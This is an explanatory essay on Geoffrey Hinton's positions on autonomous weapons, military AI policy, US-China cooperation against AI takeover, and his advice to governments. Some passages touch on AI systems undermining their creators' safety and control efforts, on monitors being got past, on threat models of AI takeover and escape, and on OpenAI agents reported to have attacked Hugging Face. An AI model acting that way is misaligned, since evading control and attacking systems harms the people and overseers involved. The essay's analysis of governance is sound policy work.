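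Blinding lasers are a more hopeful example, because governments banned them in 1995, before they came into general use. But armies could easily give them up because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. Autonomous weapons promise a much bigger advantage, so Hinton's pessimism is reasonable.

### The treaty talks

The laser ban is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2019 it agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles. The treaty's members later asked the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's 2026 review conference. A new protocol would bind only the countries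 that ratified it.

Supporters of a ban have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, lobbied for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
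| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| November 2025, committee stage | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

The resolutions passed by large majorities but are not legally binding, and Russia voted against all three. A treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the countries most able to build the weapons.

Negotiators also disagree about what they are trying to ban. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that he had seen heated arguments at the UN in which people were "just talking past each other". Some were imagining the Terminator and others something much simpler.

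The Phalanx gun shows why the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon matters. Navies mount it on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, and in its automatic mode it finds and fires at them faster than a sailor could approve each shot. It meets most definitions, yet few people want to ban it. Navies will object to a treaty that covers it, but if the treaty exempts defensive weapons, armies will describe their weapons as defensive.

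Noam Lubell, a law professor, told a committee of the UK Parliament that it would be better to write principles that apply to any system "regardless of how we define them". His fellow witness Daragh Murray worried that the existing definitions were too narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross has suggested banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users can't predict, and restricting the rest. The ban would not apply to the Phalanx when it shoots at missiles, but it would cover the machines Hinton describes.

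#### How would anyone check?

An inspector can count missiles or test the soil near a chemical factory, but a drone that waits for a person's approval before it fires can be otherwise identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove that step with a software update. Countries could agree to keep tamper-proof records of who approved each attack. These would help investigators after a war, but they wouldn't show what software a drone will run in the next one.

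This difficulty strengthens the case for having autonomous weapons as a deterrent, because a country that gives them up might invite an attack if it can't tell whether its enemy is cheating. Hinton's remark about Ukraine accepts much of this reasoning. The reasoning applies to one country disarming alone rather than to a ban that everyone follows, but Hinton doesn't expect rivals to cooperate on weapons.

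A partial ban might still be worthwhile. Countries that signed it would find it harder to buy and sell the banned weapons openly, and their officers would risk prosecution for using them. The 1997 treaty against landmines worked partly this way, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Laws that leave out the army

In a June 2025 podcast interview, Hinton complained that governments were willing to regulate companies and people but not themselves. His example was the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

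*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Act as excluding defence entirely. The word "exclusively" makes the exemption a little narrower than that. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and armies must still follow the civilian rules for its civilian business. The Act also applies to a police force that takes over a system built for soldiers. But a company that makes targeting software only for armies has no duties under the Act.

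The legislators gave their reasons in the Act's preamble. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and national security work has its own operational needs and national rules. They also thought international law was the more appropriate way to regulate lethal force.

The first reason answers part of Hinton's complaint well, since the EU can't take a power its members never gave it. The argument about international law is much weaker. Nature explains that no specific legal framework covers autonomy or AI in weapons. The general laws of war apply, and they require, for example, that an army be able to use a weapon in a way that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. They don't specify how thoroughly anyone must test the software or how long a person must spend checking its advice. European lawmakers left those questions to international law, and the countries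 negotiating it haven't settled them.

Other governments have made similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, does not cover national defence. South Korea's main AI law exempts systems developed solely for defence or national security. The United States has no general AI law. The week before Hinton's NBC interview appeared, Donald Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI for national security.

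Military secrecy is a good reason not to publish an army's test results, but it doesn't justify having no outside tests. Governments already let cleared inspectors examine secret nuclear sites for safety. They could do the same for AI weapons without a treaty or any rival's agreement.

### Google drops its pledge

When neither treaties nor domestic laws set limits, a company's own policy can determine what an army gets. Google, where Hinton then worked, adopted such a policy in 2018 after thousands of its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

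On 4 February 2025 Google removed both promises. In a post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security", according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended Trump's inauguration. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". A former employee, obviously frustrated, quoted the remark in Transformer.

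That April, CBS News wrote that Hinton seemed "particularly disappointed" by the reversal, though it didn't quote him about it. Andrew Ng, who also disagrees with Hinton about open weights, was "very glad" about the reversal (Greenwood (2025), in *Andrew Ng backs Google’s military pivot*). Ng thinks an American company shouldn't refuse to help American soldiers.

Hinton told NBC that only public pressure would restrain the big AI companies. Google made its pledge under pressure from its own staff, but the pledge lasted less than seven years, and no outsider could enforce it.

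### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to get a contract that barred the Pentagon from using Claude with autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk.

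The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic was worried about. According to Fortune (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". That wording still allows weapons with very little human involvement. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and a commander might meet that standard by switching on a weapon and letting it pick targets within an area.

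Much of the dispute was about who should decide how the government uses technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, thought the government should have the final say, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and he accused Amodei of having a "God-complex". There is a serious democratic argument for his view, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But a supplier is normally free to refuse a sale, and the Pentagon could have bought from somebody else. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reported that emails a court later released confirm that the two men were arguing over guardrails, not access to Claude.

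Hegseth carried out his threat. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

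Hinton doesn't appear to have taken a prominent part in this dispute, and his case against the weapons differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic said it wanted to limit Claude to what the technology could "reliably and responsibly do", an objection that weakens as models improve. Hinton worries that the weapons will make invasions easier, and better technology would make that problem worse because more reliable robot soldiers would be more useful to an invader.

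### AI targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military reportedly used Claude in the operation a day after the Pentagon declared Claude's maker a security risk (WBUR, 2026). Claude reportedly ran inside Maven, which the software company Palantir now supplies. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

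One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November.

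Supporters of military AI say it makes attacks more precise. Trump's memorandum promises operations "that minimize harm to civilians", and the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. They could be right about each attack and still be wrong about the war. Suppose planners working by hand choose 100 targets a day and get 5% of them wrong, while planners using AI choose 1,000 and get only 1% wrong:

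- by hand: 100 × 5% = 5 wrong targets a day
- with AI: 1,000 × 1% = 10 wrong targets a day

The AI is five times as accurate, but the number of mistakes doubles. The total could still be lower if the war ends sooner as a result. Business Insider reported that the administration had also gutted a Pentagon office that worked to reduce civilian deaths. That makes the administration's promise of precision harder to believe.

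If a person approved every strike, as Amodei said, Maven is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and the ban Hinton spent a decade asking for would not have applied to it. Lubell had warned the British committee that some of the problems might arise earlier in the targeting process, when software identifies objects. At one target every 86 seconds, ten officers dividing the work equally would each have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be long enough to notice a school in a recent photograph, but not if the only photograph was years old. A rule to prevent that kind of mistake would have to specify how recent the evidence must be and how carefully a person must check it before approving an attack.

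## Why does Hinton expect the United States and China to cooperate against AI takeover?

Hinton expects the United States and China to cooperate to stop AI from taking over because neither government wants to lose power to a machine. If Chinese researchers discovered how to make a superintelligence that never wanted control, he argues, Beijing would gain by telling Washington, because an American system that escaped would be dangerous in China too. He expects the two countries to keep hacking each other, building autonomous weapons and spreading fake videos, because each hopes to gain an advantage over the other.

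This is a good argument for sharing some kinds of safety research, but a much weaker one for expecting either country to slow down, because a government that fears AI takeover may be more afraid of losing the AI race. By late 2026 the two governments were talking about AI risks but hadn't agreed on any limit to development.

### The Cold War comparison

Hinton bases his optimism on US-Soviet cooperation during the Cold War. In remarks broadcast on *世界周刊* (2026), a weekly programme from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, he said that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the 1950s to prevent a global nuclear war, although they opposed each other on much else.

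Hinton overstates how much the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in the 1950s. They agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly started a nuclear war, and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests that summer. If AI follows the same course, cooperation will come after a very frightening accident, which is also when Hinton expects rules on autonomous weapons.

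The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided nuclear war without ending their arms race. By the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Warheads do nothing until launched, so each side could build more and still hope to avoid a war. A highly capable AI might be dangerous as soon as its developers run it, even in a test. Preventing takeover could therefore require limits on the AI race itself, and the two superpowers didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

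Hinton may also be too pessimistic about the areas where he expects no cooperation. Chinese and Western scientists who met in London called on governments to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Two governments that hack each other can still agree that no criminal gang should be able to shut down a country's banks. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly kept their own nuclear weapons while backing a treaty to stop other countries from getting them.

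### Hinton in Shanghai

Hinton took his argument to Shanghai in July 2025, apparently on his first visit to China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, gives the fullest account of the visit. On 24 July he met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo. He also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, and told him that AI "must remain under human control". The official accounts of the meetings don't record which dangers they discussed in detail, so it is unclear how hard Hinton pressed the officials on takeover.

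In his speech at the World AI Conference on 26 July, Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, whose owner can either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill anyone when it grows up. He thinks AI is too useful for countries to get rid of, so they have to learn how to make it benevolent. He proposed an international network of AI safety institutes that would work on this and share their results, as TMTPost reported.

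Hinton had just attended the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in the same city from 22 to 25 July. The meeting produced a statement called the Shanghai Consensus, and both Concordia AI and Huanqiu, a Chinese state-owned news site, list him among its signatories. Yoshua Bengio took part remotely and also signed. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun.

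The signatories wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe, and called for more research on AI that is safe by design. They also wanted countries to commit to verifiable red lines for how AI systems behave. This goes further than the network in Hinton's speech, because red lines require a way to detect violations, while institutes could start exchanging research right away without any inspections.

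On the day of Hinton's speech, Premier Li Qiang presented China's own plan, a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs. The conference also issued an action plan that called for shared testing platforms and for countries to exchange information about threats. Concordia AI noted that nobody had named a government body to carry out the action plan. Much of what Li and his ministers said was about giving poorer countries access to AI, which has little to do with takeover.

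Hinton's network would need a Chinese member and an American one. The obvious Chinese candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions. A government official publicly confirmed that it had state support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment a month before the speech, thought it faced substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad. The American government had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which suggests little enthusiasm for the risks Hinton wants to address.

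### What can rivals share?

Countries will be reluctant to share safety research if it helps a rival build better AI. But Hinton argues that making AI benevolent is largely a separate problem from making it intelligent, so a country could test a safety method on its best secret model, then publish the method without sharing the model.

| Safety work | What a rival could learn from it | Can countries share it? |
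|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown | Little about building a better model | Yes |
| Reports of accidents | Where a company's security failed | Mostly |
| Training on examples of good behaviour | Little beyond the method itself | Mostly |
| Tests for hacking or biological skills | Which abilities to train, and sometimes dangerous facts | With care |
| Study of a model's inner workings | Possibly how to design a more efficient model | Sometimes |
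| Monitoring and containment | How to get past the monitors | In outline |
| Training on people's ratings of answers | How to make a model much more useful | Not without helping the rival |

Training on people's ratings is the best-known counterexample to Hinton's premise. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots worth paying for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A rival that secretly learned the method would have improved its model in customers' eyes as much as by making it more than a hundred times larger.

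Much other safety work fits his premise well. Anthropic published its finding that stories about well-behaved AIs reduce blackmail, so any Chinese laboratory can try the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research on audits, on measuring risk and on assessing whether people could lose control of a system. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included participants from Huawei, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and Microsoft. Agreeing on a list of topics is easier than handing over unpublished results, but the list would at least give Hinton's institutes a starting point.

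Another problem is that governments may want obedient AI more than benevolent AI. An American general would want an AI that reliably follows American orders, and a method for producing one would be just as useful to the Chinese army. A method for making AI care about everyone would be safer to share, but neither army would be keen to use an AI that cared about enemy soldiers. Hinton's premise therefore applies best to benevolent AI, which is the kind governments are least likely to fund.

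### When is shared fear enough?

Suppose both countries are racing, and each will gain 50 if people keep control of AI and nothing if AI takes over. One country finds a safety method. If only that country uses it, the chance of takeover is 15%, and if both use it the chance falls to 10%. The country's expected gain is:

- if it keeps the method secret: 50 × 0.85 = 42.5
- if it shares the method: 50 × 0.90 = 45

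The first country should share the method even if the other gives nothing in return. But if the method also improves the rival's models, so that the first country's gain falls from 50 to 46, sharing is worth 46 × 0.90 = 41.4 and secrecy is better. The shared-interest argument therefore depends on the technical premise that the method can be shared without improving the rival's models.

Slowing down is harder to arrange. Suppose each country gets 60 if both slow down enough to make AI safe. If one races alone and people keep control, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and people keep control, each gets 50. There is no chance of takeover if both slow down and a 50% chance if anybody races. The expected results are as follows, with the American number first:

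| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows down | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| United States races | 50, 10 | 25, 25 |

If American leaders are sure that China will slow down, they should slow down too, because 60 is more than 50. If they are sure that China will race, they should race, because 25 is more than 10. When they are unsure, it depends on *q*, the chance they give to China slowing down. They should slow down if:

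60q + 10(1 − q) > 50q + 25(1 − q)

That works out to q > 0.6, so they would have to be more than 60% confident. Inspections matter because they can raise that confidence, but they would be difficult, since inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can find out what the chips are computing.

Now suppose the chance of takeover from racing is only 15%. A country that races alone can expect 100 × 0.85 = 85, which is more than 60, so it should race even if it trusts its rival completely. With these numbers, fear of takeover is enough for cooperation only when the chance is above 40%. Hinton's private estimate of the danger is above that threshold and his public one is below it, although neither was an estimate of exactly this event.

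A single sceptical government can also prevent a deal. If Chinese leaders put the chance of takeover at 10%, they will race whatever the Americans do, and the Americans should then race too, however much they fear a takeover.

The numbers are invented, and the value of zero for a takeover is too high if it means everyone dies. Scoring it at −300 lowers the value of racing alone at a 15% risk from 85 to 40, so slowing down becomes the better choice if the other country does the same. Hinton's campaign could therefore help by persuading leaders that the loss would be enormous, even if they never accept that a takeover is likely. Each country would still have to trust the other to slow down, because in this example two racers are no more dangerous than one, so a country that slows down alone gives up the prize and remains in the same danger.

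### The official talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI after they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV's history of the talks lists nothing further until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited China and the two sides again agreed to hold government talks on AI.

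By September, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two leaders agreed to hold regular talks, next in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV he understood that the channel was already working. Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) noted that the leaders also extended their trade truce, but by only two months. It would be hard for two countries to build an inspection system together when their truce needs renewing that often.

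Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted people to keep a role in military decisions. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little.

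The talks give Hinton's prediction some support, since the rivals found something they both feared. But their clearest agreements are about weapons and accidents, where he expected less cooperation. An incident channel between the capitals might stop a mistake from becoming a battle. For example, CCTV cited a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot had misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that forces were preparing to board the ship before an officer checked. The channel would help much less with a system that was deceiving its own developers, who might not know there was anything to report.

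### Do both governments fear takeover?

Hinton thinks Chinese leaders understand AI better than American ones. In an interview on the PBS programme *Firing Line*, he called it ridiculous that Washington had proposed letting AI companies regulate themselves, and said politicians had not yet grasped the threat to human existence. The Chinese news site Guancha translated the interview, and in November 2026 ifeng (凤凰网) republished the translation under a headline saying that China's understanding was much deeper than the US government's.

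Hinton has reason to complain about the American record. Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (PBS (2025)). In September 2026, after Dario Amodei published an essay calling for leading companies to slow down, Trump rejected calls for more oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Four days after the Washington summit, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which may make a treaty on superintelligence harder to word. By November he was saying that the technology "may be too super", though it is unclear whether he is moving toward Hinton's view.

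Chinese officials have talked about control of AI for longer. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that opposes the race to superintelligence, includes an official's demand that people keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that AI systems that run their own training could escape human control. In July 2026 Xi himself spoke of the danger of losing control of AI, his first known mention of it, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech.

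According to the same analysis, Xi probably did not mean what Hinton means. An essay published the day before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, used a broader idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement. For a ruling party, "loss of control" might also mean losing control of the public, so two governments could sign a statement about keeping AI under control while disagreeing about who should control it.

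A *Qiushi* essay published on 16 November 2026 was much closer to Hinton's argument. It warned that AI might go through an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid improvement, and start pursuing aims people never intended, possibly causing human extinction. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay didn't call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs noted that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

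Chinese companies show little sign of holding back. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs thinks many people in these companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they would assign takeover a low probability, and the payoff table shows what follows from that estimate.

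### The sceptics

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people in the AI industry often tell him America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of them add that they aren't experts on China. A Chinese official could make the same argument about America, and PBS News (2026) reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* that each country sees the other as the problem.

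The sceptics are probably right that neither country will slow down soon. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) agree in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, but think the two countries still have plenty to discuss. Hinton's network could also still work, because sharing tests and training methods doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI. A speaker quoted by Tsinghua University argued for joint safety standards and emergency procedures on the grounds that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe."

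Hinton endorsed a proposal from the Dialogues' 2024 meeting in Venice that would give countries a reason to comply with common safety standards even if they distrust each other. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that countries would make access to their markets depend on meeting those standards. This could work on companies that want foreign customers, but it would have less effect on secret military laboratories.

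### Chip controls

The United States is trying to slow Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips, even as it talks to China about safety. It introduced the main controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Chinese companies have got round them partly by renting chips in data centres abroad. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, but reversed the decision that July.

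Chip controls could make it easier for the United States to slow down. If China falls a year behind, American companies can spend some of that year on safety without losing their lead, and this requires neither China's permission nor inspections of its servers. It works only if the companies do spend the time on safety, and without an agreement to do so, a longer Chinese delay may just give the leading American companies more time to race one another.

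The controls also make Hinton's plan harder to carry out. Chinese officials are less likely to believe that the United States wants to protect humanity from AI if it seems mainly to want to protect its lead. Cutting China off from foreign chips also gives it a strong reason to make its own, and if it succeeds, the rest of the world loses its best means of influencing Chinese AI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who discussed these trade-offs in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), distinguishes the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI at home and abroad. A chip shortage hurts China most in the race to build the best models, which is also the race that mainly worries Hinton. Someone who shares his fears could therefore support both the controls and his network of institutes, although Beijing might not accept the combination.

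### Paris and the United Nations

Larger groups of countries have had trouble agreeing even on principles. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance gave his speech, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The statement set no binding limits, yet the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The British government said it lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. China's signature committed it to very little, so it is weak evidence that Beijing shares Hinton's fear of takeover.

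António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has repeatedly called for international governance of AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both of which the Shanghai action plan had supported, according to Concordia AI. China has long said it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, a position that hardly constrains it while no UN body has power over its laboratories. The Trump administration told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. The "joint guardrails" Trump mentioned after the Shenzhen meeting could make a wider agreement easier if he and Xi agree on what they are.

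## Does Hinton want AI development stopped, and what has he told governments?

Hinton doesn't want governments to stop AI development, because he expects AI to do a great deal of good and doubts that anyone could stop it. But since October 2025 he has supported a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied that companies can build it safely. When he speaks directly to politicians, he mostly asks for less drastic measures, such as compulsory tests for chatbots, more safety research and a plan for mass unemployment.

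### From refusing a pause to backing a ban

The open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Hinton, who was still at Google, didn't sign. He told the New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He gave CNN a different reason, that people in China wouldn't stop if people in America did. The same week, he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

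| Date | Occasion | Position on stopping or slowing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Doesn't sign |
| May 2023 | Interviews after leaving Google | A pause is unrealistic, because China would carry on |
| February 2024 | Vector Institute conference | Slowing AI down is no longer feasible |
| July 2025 | Speech in Shanghai | AI is too useful for countries to get rid of |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Signs a call for a conditional ban |
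| February 2026 | Canadian Senate | Asks for testing, research and tax reform |
| October 2026 | Letter on AI and cybersecurity | Isolate hacking-capable models by default |

The pause letter and the superintelligence ban Hinton signed would both leave companies free to build AI that reads scans or answers telephones, so this doesn't explain why he objected to one and signed the other. The pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and would have lasted six months, whereas the ban has no end date. His objection about China also applies to both, because a Chinese company could ignore a ban on superintelligence as easily as it could have ignored a pause.

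Hinton distinguished between AI in general and superintelligence, but he also seems to have changed his mind about whether a ban is worth asking for. One likely reason is that he now expects superintelligence sooner. Another is his argument that no government wants to lose power to a machine, which gives Beijing a reason to accept a ban on superintelligence, though not a general pause. He doesn't seem to have explained the change. Stuart Russell, who also signed the 2025 statement, said the proposal wasn't a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. If that's right, Hinton's position has changed less.

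He dislikes the idea that regulating AI is the same as slowing it down. In 2026 he told a conference in Geneva that huge investments were going into persuading the public that it is, according to Black Belt News Network (2026). In February of that year, though, he came close to conceding the point to a Canadian Senate committee. In the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), he compares technology lobbyists to oil companies that complain environmental rules will leave them with less oil. "That's true," he said, "but that doesn't mean you shouldn't have regulations." This is the better argument, because a company that has to test a model thoroughly will release it later, and the delay may well be worth it.

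### Basic income in Britain

In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him and that he had advised them a universal basic income was a good idea, because he expected the gains from AI to go to the rich. The government said it had no plans to introduce one.

His favourite evidence comes from Wales, where the government paid about 600 young people leaving foster or residential care £1,600 a month before tax for two years. He told the Canadian senators that he didn't know the amount but "it wasn't huge", and that it had made a huge difference. But it came to £19,200 a year, slightly more than full-time adult minimum-wage pay when the scheme began. The scheme was temporary and covered a small group, which Hinton acknowledged made it easier to run. It is some evidence that cash helps vulnerable teenagers, but it can't show what would happen if a whole country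 received it.

Hinton was less critical of Britain's record on safety. He praised the Bletchley summit and the roughly £100 million that Rishi Sunak's government spent on a research group, now the AI Security Institute, which he considers one of the best in the world. But he criticized Sunak for then deciding against regulation.

### Jobs, and who will pay the taxes

Hinton discussed AI and jobs with Bernie Sanders at a public event at Georgetown University in Washington in November 2025. He said technology companies were spending about a trillion dollars on data centres and chips, betting that they could earn it back by selling AI that does people's work more cheaply.

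This is better evidence of what investors hope for than of what will happen. Investors can be wrong, and a company can also make money from AI that helps its customers' staff do more, as happened with radiologists. Hinton argues that displaced workers will have nowhere to go this time. Farm labourers who lost their jobs to machines could become waiters or clerks, but he told the senators that AI will be able to do the new jobs too.

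Hinton was fairly careful about job-loss forecasts. When a senator mentioned a forecast of 300 million lost jobs by 2030, he replied, "who knows?" He called it crazy to say that AI would replace only 2% of jobs, a figure he attributed to Gary Marcus, and equally crazy to say it would quickly replace all of them. Many of his former students in the industry expect massive unemployment within a few years, but he thinks it may take longer. No such rise had appeared in the overall American unemployment figures by late 2026.

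By then he had also noticed a problem with his advice to Downing Street. Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so mass unemployment would cut that revenue just as millions of people needed support. He told the senators that Bill Gates had suggested taxing AI agents that replace workers.

Suppose an employer replaces someone who earns $60,000 and pays $15,000 in tax with an AI agent that costs $10,000 a year. The government loses the $15,000 and has to find another $20,000 for the worker's basic income. If it taxes the agent at $30,000 and the employer's profits at 25%, the sums are:

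- employer's extra profit: $60,000 − $10,000 − $30,000 = $20,000
- government's new revenue: $30,000 + 25% × $20,000 = $35,000

The new revenue exactly covers the loss and the basic income, and the employer still gains from the switch, so the tax base doesn't have to disappear. But a *universal* basic income also goes to people who still have jobs, which costs far more. Agents are also hard to count. One program might do a tenth of the work of fifty people, and its owner would have an incentive to call it ordinary software or run it from another country.

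Hinton also used an argument from David Duvenaud, an AI safety researcher at Toronto who was due to testify after him. The argument is that governments listen to people partly because they need their taxes, so a state that gets its money from machines might stop listening. If that is right, a basic income could keep people fed but leave them with little power. Hinton said a basic income wouldn't restore the dignity of people who had lost their sense of purpose.

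### What he asked of Canada

When a Canadian senator asked where he would start if he were in Parliament, Hinton said he was "a complete amateur at policy", then chose chatbot testing and unemployment. His answer did not include a ban on superintelligence, which he had endorsed four months earlier.

Hinton wanted companies to test chatbots for every known problem and to publish both the tests and the results. He said that releasing a chatbot without testing extensively whether it might encourage suicide "ought to be a crime". But he didn't blame the companies for everything. One senator raised the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an AI company had chosen not to alert anyone about the killer. Hinton guessed that thousands of other users had equally frightening profiles, which would have made it hard to know whom to report.

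Canada can't match American or Chinese spending on AI. One of Hinton's students left the Vector Institute, where he could have 100 specialised chips to himself, for a job with Elon Musk that offered 100,000 chips. Hinton therefore wanted Canada to join other medium-sized countries, especially European ones, in banning chatbots that hadn't passed strict tests. He thought American companies would comply everywhere, because they want to sell the same chatbot in every market.

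The plan is sensible, since a company will usually run one extra set of tests rather than lose a market of 450 million people. It would work less well against the danger that worries him most, because a company can keep a model out of Europe and still use it at home. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a rule about products on sale wouldn't have applied to them.

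Hinton could ask only for research on that larger danger, and he thought perhaps 1% of AI researchers were doing it. He said "I think we're toast" if nobody finds a solution before AI becomes more intelligent than people.

He also admitted that he had been too busy to take up the Canadian government's offers to comment on its AI strategy. He sees his main job as educating the public. He argued that politicians began to resist the energy companies only after voters understood climate change, and he hopes that voters who are nervous about their jobs will put similar pressure on the technology companies.

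### Dublin, 13 November 2026

Hinton met with the EU's leaders, who could carry out the plan he had described in Ottawa. They also had their own reasons to listen. *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) described escalating cyber threats across the Union, and Hinton had just predicted a cyberattack on the scale of Chernobyl.

The leaders met in private, and press reports are clearer about Hinton's warning than about any specific request. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reports that he urged caution over runaway AI and said humanity could be "toast" if people can't control it. He had given the Canadian senators the same conditional warning.

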